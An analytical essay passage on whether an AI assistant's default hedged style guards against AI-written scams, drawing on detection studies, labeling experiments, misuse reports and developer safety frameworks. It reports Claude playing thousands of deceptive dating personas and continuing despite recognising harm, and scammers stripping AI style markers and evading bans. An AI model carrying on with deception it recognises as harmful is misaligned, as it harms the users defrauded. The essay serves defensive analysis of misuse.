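Most people are poor at recognising machine text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes six earlier experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether self-introductions, the kind of text scammers write when they set up a profile, were machine-written. The participants were right 50–52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

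People who often write with language models can be far better at recognising machine text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid readers to judge 300 articles, half of them by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. Four readers who rarely used such models, or never used them for writing, recognised 57% of the machine articles in the first batch but mistook about half of the human ones for machine text. Five readers who used models for writing recognised 93% and mistook about 4%. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

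In two batches of machine articles rewritten to hide their origin, the majority verdict of the five readers was right every time. The readers relied on typical vocabulary and predictable structure, and some of both remained after the rewriting. This further supports premise 1, that the manner persists, although the evidence concerns articles and not scams. The group did better than its individual members, however, and one of the five recognised none of the 30 rewritten articles by o1-pro.

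In Jones and Bergen's games, however, people who often used chatbots were no better at spotting the model. The two results may not conflict, because an article of several hundred words contains many more clues than a few messages of up to 300 characters, and using a chatbot is not the same as editing its prose every day. There were also very few expert readers. The victim of a romance scam sees short messages and has no panel of experts to vote on them, so the Turing test is probably the better guide to whether a victim would spot the model.

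### When people know that a machine wrote it

Recognizing that they are talking to an AI protects people only if it changes how they respond. Many experiments have tested whether it does by telling people that a text came from AI, which has the advantage of keeping the text the same.

Labeling a political argument as AI-written makes little difference to how persuasive it is. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average. The effect was about 1 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, which could be chance. It was nearly the same with the AI label as with no label.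 Older people reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one, which could matter for fraud aimed at them. The data are from 2024, and calling the AI an expert may have made the label more flattering than a plain one.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, repeated the test in live conversations between 1,500 British adults and a version of GPT-5.6 that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with a prominent one. The label added almost no information, since 98–99% of participants in every group said afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot. The researchers think the chatbot's polished style and the amount of information it supplied had made this obvious. If they are right, the model persuaded people even though its manner had shown nearly all of them that it was a chatbot.

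A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, which told it to change their minds and hide that aim. For them, the effect fell by about half, to 6.3 points. Knowing the chatbot's aim protected people much more than knowing it was a machine. A model's style may reveal that it is a machine, but it is less likely to reveal that the person using it is trying to steal from them.

Labels may affect what people think of a source more than they affect its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports this pattern for a flattering chatbot in an experiment with 2,610 people. This pattern may also explain why earlier findings looked mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written, but such ratings don't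 measure how far anyone's opinion moved.

The clearest evidence on the other side comes from health. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 debate it with a chatbot. Among those who knew it was an AI, confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points. Among those who believed they were talking to a person, it fell by about 13, although the chatbot had the same instructions. If a model's manner gave it away as effectively as this label did, the shortfall would be

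shortfall = 1 − 7.1/12.9 ≈ 45%

This may be too high because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their supposedly human partner was real, so those who remained may have been unusually trusting. The excluded people were similar in age, education and initial belief, and the result held after the researchers adjusted for a difference in gender, but the two groups could still have differed in trust.

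Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had used nearly the same method for conspiracy theories in general in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, and found that the label made no meaningful difference. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about who is speaking when the subject affects them personally, and that attitudes to AI may have worsened since then. If personal stakes explain the difference, the source should matter in a scam too, since the victim's savings are at risk.

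Knowing that a message came from an AI may matter even more when the message is worthless unless a person wrote it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. One possible reason is that an AI-generated photograph is no evidence that anything happened, whereas an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. A declaration of love is more like the photograph than the argument, but none of these experiments tested one.

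## Whether developers can rely on style as a safeguard

A developer who counts on an assistant's default manner to weaken scams is relying on premises 3 and 4, that attackers leave the manner in place and that it stays much the same from one release to the next. The main argument for relying on it is that most fraudsters are probably careless, so even a small extra step will put some of them off. A recognisable style might also help readers and spam filters spot scams. AI companies' reports on misuse of their models contain some evidence about how careless fraudsters are.

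### How much effort fraudsters put into wording

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes fraud networks that the company had banned from ChatGPT. Most of their requests were for fairly simple tasks such as translation. In one example, from OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025), accounts apparently in Cambodia translated short comments between Urdu and English for a fake-job scam.

These scammers may not have cared much about style, but a translation usually keeps the original's length and content, so the victim gets roughly what the scammer wrote. An attacker who is careless about wording can therefore still avoid sending text in the assistant's default manner.

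Other operators put more effort into style. One operation had ChatGPT invent biographies for fake investment experts and then write messages in their voices. According to OpenAI, romance scammers generated short, conversational comments and then increasingly affectionate messages. In a phishing case, the attackers often asked for a different tone, regional vocabulary or references to particular institutions, although OpenAI found that they had left implausible contact details in the signatures, which a recipient could check.

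Some fraudsters want the polish that an assistant supplies by default. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes a recruitment scam, mainly in Eastern Europe, whose operators gave Claude clumsy English and asked it to make the text read like a native speaker's. Such fraudsters have no reason to change the assistant's default manner, because it probably helps the scam.

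The most elaborate example is an espionage case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which a China-based operation tried to covertly recruit people in Syria. The operator didn't speak Arabic, so Claude wrote the messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies, and checked the quality of the deception in the role of an expert consultant. Someone who puts in that much effort is unlikely to accept an unhelpful tone.

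None of these accounts gives the share of attackers who specify a tone. Anthropic describes its cases as notable rather than typical, and investigators are more likely to notice an elaborate operation than one person who asks for an ordinary-looking letter and sends it unchanged. Attackers who leave the assistant's default style in place may therefore be more common than the published cases suggest.

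Many attackers may also be putting their effort into things other than wording. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, discussing Anthropic's data on 832 accounts, notes that 67.3% used AI to write malware, while the use of AI to improve phishing messages fell by 8.6%. The decline could mean attackers don't think better wording is worth the trouble, or that they are satisfied with the wording they have.

### Why a few skilled attackers matter more

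Even if most attackers leave the manner in place, most victims may not receive messages written in it. The number of messages matters more than the number of attackers. If the messages are otherwise equally effective, then

overall loss = share of messages in the default manner × shortfall

Suppose that 90 of 100 fraudsters keep the assistant's default manner and send 100 messages each, while the other 10 change it and use software to send 10,000 messages each. Only 9,000 of the 109,000 messages, about 8%, are in the default manner. If that manner makes a message 25% less effective, it reduces the overall effectiveness of the messages by about 2%, even though most of the fraudsters kept it.

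Real operations can be very lopsided too. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as many of the people on them. During two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, talked with at least 25,000 users, and wrote about 2.36 million messages, nearly 170,000 a day.

The studio's standing instructions told these personas never to reveal that they were automated, and moved them through a fixed series of conversational stages. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, including when users mentioned serious illness, but carried on. The instructions looked like an ordinary role-play, so the studio did not need an elaborate jailbreak, and it could use them to set Claude's manner in every conversation.

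A skilled person can also sell such work to people who lack the skill. Anthropic compares the dating apps to a 2025 case in which someone offered other scammers a Telegram bot that wrote dating-app messages. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'Organised crime operating like a tech startup'* that EvilToken, a group that sells phishing as a service, has used AI to personalise attacks. Customers of such services don't need to know how to write a prompt.

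A careless seller could instead pass the assistant's default manner on to every customer. But customers have a reason to leave if the messages don't work, so competition should favour more effective sellers.

### Whether attackers would notice the problem

The more protection an assistant's default manner provides, the more attackers gain by removing it, which may take only a one-sentence instruction. If the manner reduced fraudsters' clicks by a quarter, changing it would bring them a third more, but if it reduced clicks by 5%, changing it would bring only about 5% more. A large reduction is therefore less likely to last than a small one.

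However, an attacker has to notice the shortfall first. Someone who always uses the default manner has nothing to compare it with, and even an attacker who tries two versions would need thousands of recipients to detect a 25% difference. Small operators may therefore keep using a manner that costs them money.

Large operators are better able to find instructions that avoid suspicion. The dating-app studio tracked which users had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot. With 25,000 users, it could have tried different instructions and kept the ones that aroused the least suspicion, without knowing why they worked. Anthropic does not report that the studio did this.

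Attackers can also learn from public discussion. OpenAI saw scam operations, probably based in Cambodia, ask ChatGPT to remove em dashes from its output, possibly in reaction to earlier bans or to online conversations about signs of AI writing. This weakens the argument that a recognisable style helps readers, because scammers hear about the best-known signs too. Less familiar signs may remain, and the expert readers in the study by Russell and colleagues could still use them, but few recipients have that skill.

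### How the manner can change without an attacker

Premise 4 can fail even if no attacker thinks about tone. The jailbreak tax is a precedent. This accidental protection shrank as Claude models improved, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on it. Persuasiveness also changed between the two versions of GPT-4o.

Developers have good reasons to remove the traits that might weaken a scam, because hedges and padding could also weaken a job application or a charity appeal. If users dislike these traits, developers will probably try to train them out. They may not think of this as removing a safeguard, because they never designed the traits as one.

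A developer's ordinary checks might miss the change. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google repeats a full assessment of a model's dangerous abilities if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or a material improvement in performance that could undermine the earlier case for its safety. To decide whether a version meets that test, Google considers features such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and may also run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous abilities.

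If a new version of the assistant differed only in that it no longer hedged, it might score the same on mathematics and coding benchmarks, so the developer could miss the change. If the safety case depended on hedging, the developer would need separate tests for hedging and its effect on people.

A developer also can't control what happens to a model once other people have its weights. Google warns that releasing or modifying weights may let people remove any safeguard added in training, which would include a protective style.

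It is less clear whether developers can rely on style when another company trains its own model on an assistant's answers, a method called *distillation*. Anthropic says its safeguards against misuse do not carry over to models that others distil from Claude without permission. Claude's manner might carry over, because the new model learns by imitating Claude's answers. In that case the manner would outlast the refusals, as premise 1 requires. But the new model's owner could change its style with further training.

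Attackers can also switch assistants. OpenAI (2025) linked an influence operation it had disrupted to one Anthropic later exposed. Even if one company kept its assistant's manner stable, a fraudster who found that assistant unhelpful could try another company's.

### Making style a deliberate safeguard

A developer could address premise 4 by deliberately training the model to keep every letter mild and hedged, even when the user asks for something sharper, and testing each release for this. That would be more reliable than a default style that nobody monitors. But a fraudster could still delete the hedges by hand, and honest users would get the same weakened letters.

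In an invented example, people ask an assistant for a million letters, of which 100 are scams, and the protective style adds ten seconds to the reading of each honest letter. That adds up to nearly 2,800 hours. If fraudsters edit the style out of half the scams and it makes the other 50 a quarter less effective, the benefit equals stopping 12 or 13 scams completely. That is about 220 hours of extra reading for each scam stopped. If fraudsters edit the style out of 90 scams, the figure rises to about 1,100 hours.

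Stopping one scam that would reach thousands of people might be worth even 1,100 hours of honest users' time. But the calculation leaves out the job applications and appeals that fail because they sound hesitant. It also assumes a 25% shortfall, which no experiment on phishing emails has established. If courtesy makes a fake bank letter more believable, the assistant's default manner would waste honest users' time and help the fraudster.

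A more hesitant assistant might also be worse at protecting people from fraud. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to carry them out. If someone pastes in a fake bank letter and asks whether it is real, an assistant that hedges everything might answer that there could possibly be some reasons for caution. In a medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people agreed less often with an AI that expressed doubt, so a bank customer might dismiss a correct warning.

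Hedging is useful when the assistant is unsure, but a style meant to limit misuse would also add hedges when the assistant was confident, so readers could no longer tell which ones to take seriously.

Developers could affect fewer honest users by weakening only the letters that look suspicious. But a developer that can identify a suspicious request can also refuse it, ask what the letter is for or review the account. Unlike a refusal, a quietly weakened letter may not alert the fraudster, who may therefore not try again. However, honest people whose requests trigger the filter by mistake would get poor work without knowing why. The method would miss requests that look harmless, where the assistant's usual manner is most likely to survive.

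Limits on a model's ability are harder for a user to undo than its default style. Anthropic describes a researcher who used Claude to plan risky experiments on bird flu. Anthropic's biological safety filters confined the work to its weakest models, which could give much less help. The researcher could not get the stronger models' knowledge by asking for a different tone or editing the answer. This approach works less well against fraud, because a scam letter needs so little expertise that even a weak model can write one.

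### Protections that do not depend on wording

Sender authentication lets a mail server check whether an email really comes from the domain in its address. It can stop an email that forges a bank's own address, however well written. It doesn't stop an email from a similar-looking address or from a hijacked account, as in the lateral phishing that Bethany and colleagues studied.

When the victim tries to pay, a bank can delay an unusual transfer, or warn the customer if the name they entered doesn't match the account. The fraudster may talk the victim into ignoring a warning, but can't make the names match by rewriting the original letter.

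AI companies can also monitor accounts. A single message from a dating-app persona looks like harmless role-play, but thousands of personas run by one operator do not. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the apps and shared its findings with other AI companies.

Bans have limits too. In a case involving virus research, Anthropic banned an operator's accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The operator also changed the software to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Bans may still be useful, because finding new accounts takes more work than changing a sentence in a prompt.

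The dating apps illustrate this difference in cost. Claude couldn't make live video calls or follow users back on social media, so the studio recruited people to do both, roughly one for every three AI personas. It paid them for messages, calls and follows. A user who insisted on a video call could still have been fooled, but each call took a worker's time and cost the studio money, while changing the personas' tone would have cost almost nothing.

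### What developers' safety frameworks say

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. None of these frameworks treats a model's default manner as protection against misuse, and only some cover persuasion.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its main document on severe risks, in April 2025. OpenAI explained that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria for severe harm. The blogger thezvi, who quotes this explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found it unconvincing.

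Outside researchers also disagreed about the decision. One told Fortune (2025) that it was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Another thought it reasonable to address malicious persuasion through OpenAI's terms of service, partly because the risk is hard to evaluate before release. If the risk is that hard to evaluate, this is also a reason not to rely on style, because a developer that can't measure how persuasive its model is can't tell how much the default manner reduces that persuasiveness.

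OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, does cover harmful manipulation. It defines three levels of danger for each of the other risks, such as cyberattacks, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, so its position on persuasion could change.

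Google has defined a level for harmful manipulation, which it also calls exploratory. A model reaches this level if, while interacting with people, it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding to expected harm on a severe scale. Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI, so the definition concerns uplift. It is a better fit for a chatbot that talks to its victim than for a letter that a fraudster sends.

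Google's examples of possible safeguards for models that reach a dangerous level are safety training, monitoring, account moderation, detecting and fixing jailbreaks, user verification, and rewards for people who report weaknesses. Safety training could affect a model's style, but Google does not list style itself as a safeguard.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for the misuse of persuasion. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might commit sabotage, and the automation of research. The framework Anthropic published to comply with California law doesn't list manipulation as a risk either. Anthropic deals with scams through its usage policy and bans accounts that break it.

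The scaling policy gives some weight to a model's character. A developer arguing that its AI will not commit sabotage could cite evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive or manipulate users. But that evidence concerns what the model might do on its own initiative, and doesn't cover a model that writes a deceptive letter because a fraudster asked for one.

These omissions don't show that the companies have tested the default manner and found it useless. The frameworks deal with disasters, and most fraud falls well below that scale. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The companies also publish *system cards*, which report safety tests for individual models and could discuss style.

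It would also be odd for these frameworks to credit the default manner, given how developers are expected to test a model's abilities. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU's code of practice for AI developers, calls for the best available methods of drawing out those abilities, so that tests don't underestimate them. Google tries to test systems with the kinds of additions that attackers might use. OpenAI treats the result of a single such test as a minimum, because people may later find ways to get more from the model.

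These tests are meant to measure B in the shortfall formula, the effect after someone has changed the manner. A test of the default manner would measure D. A safety case that used D to estimate the risk from attackers would have to show that attackers send the model's first output. The published threat reports do not show this, and several of their cases suggest the opposite.
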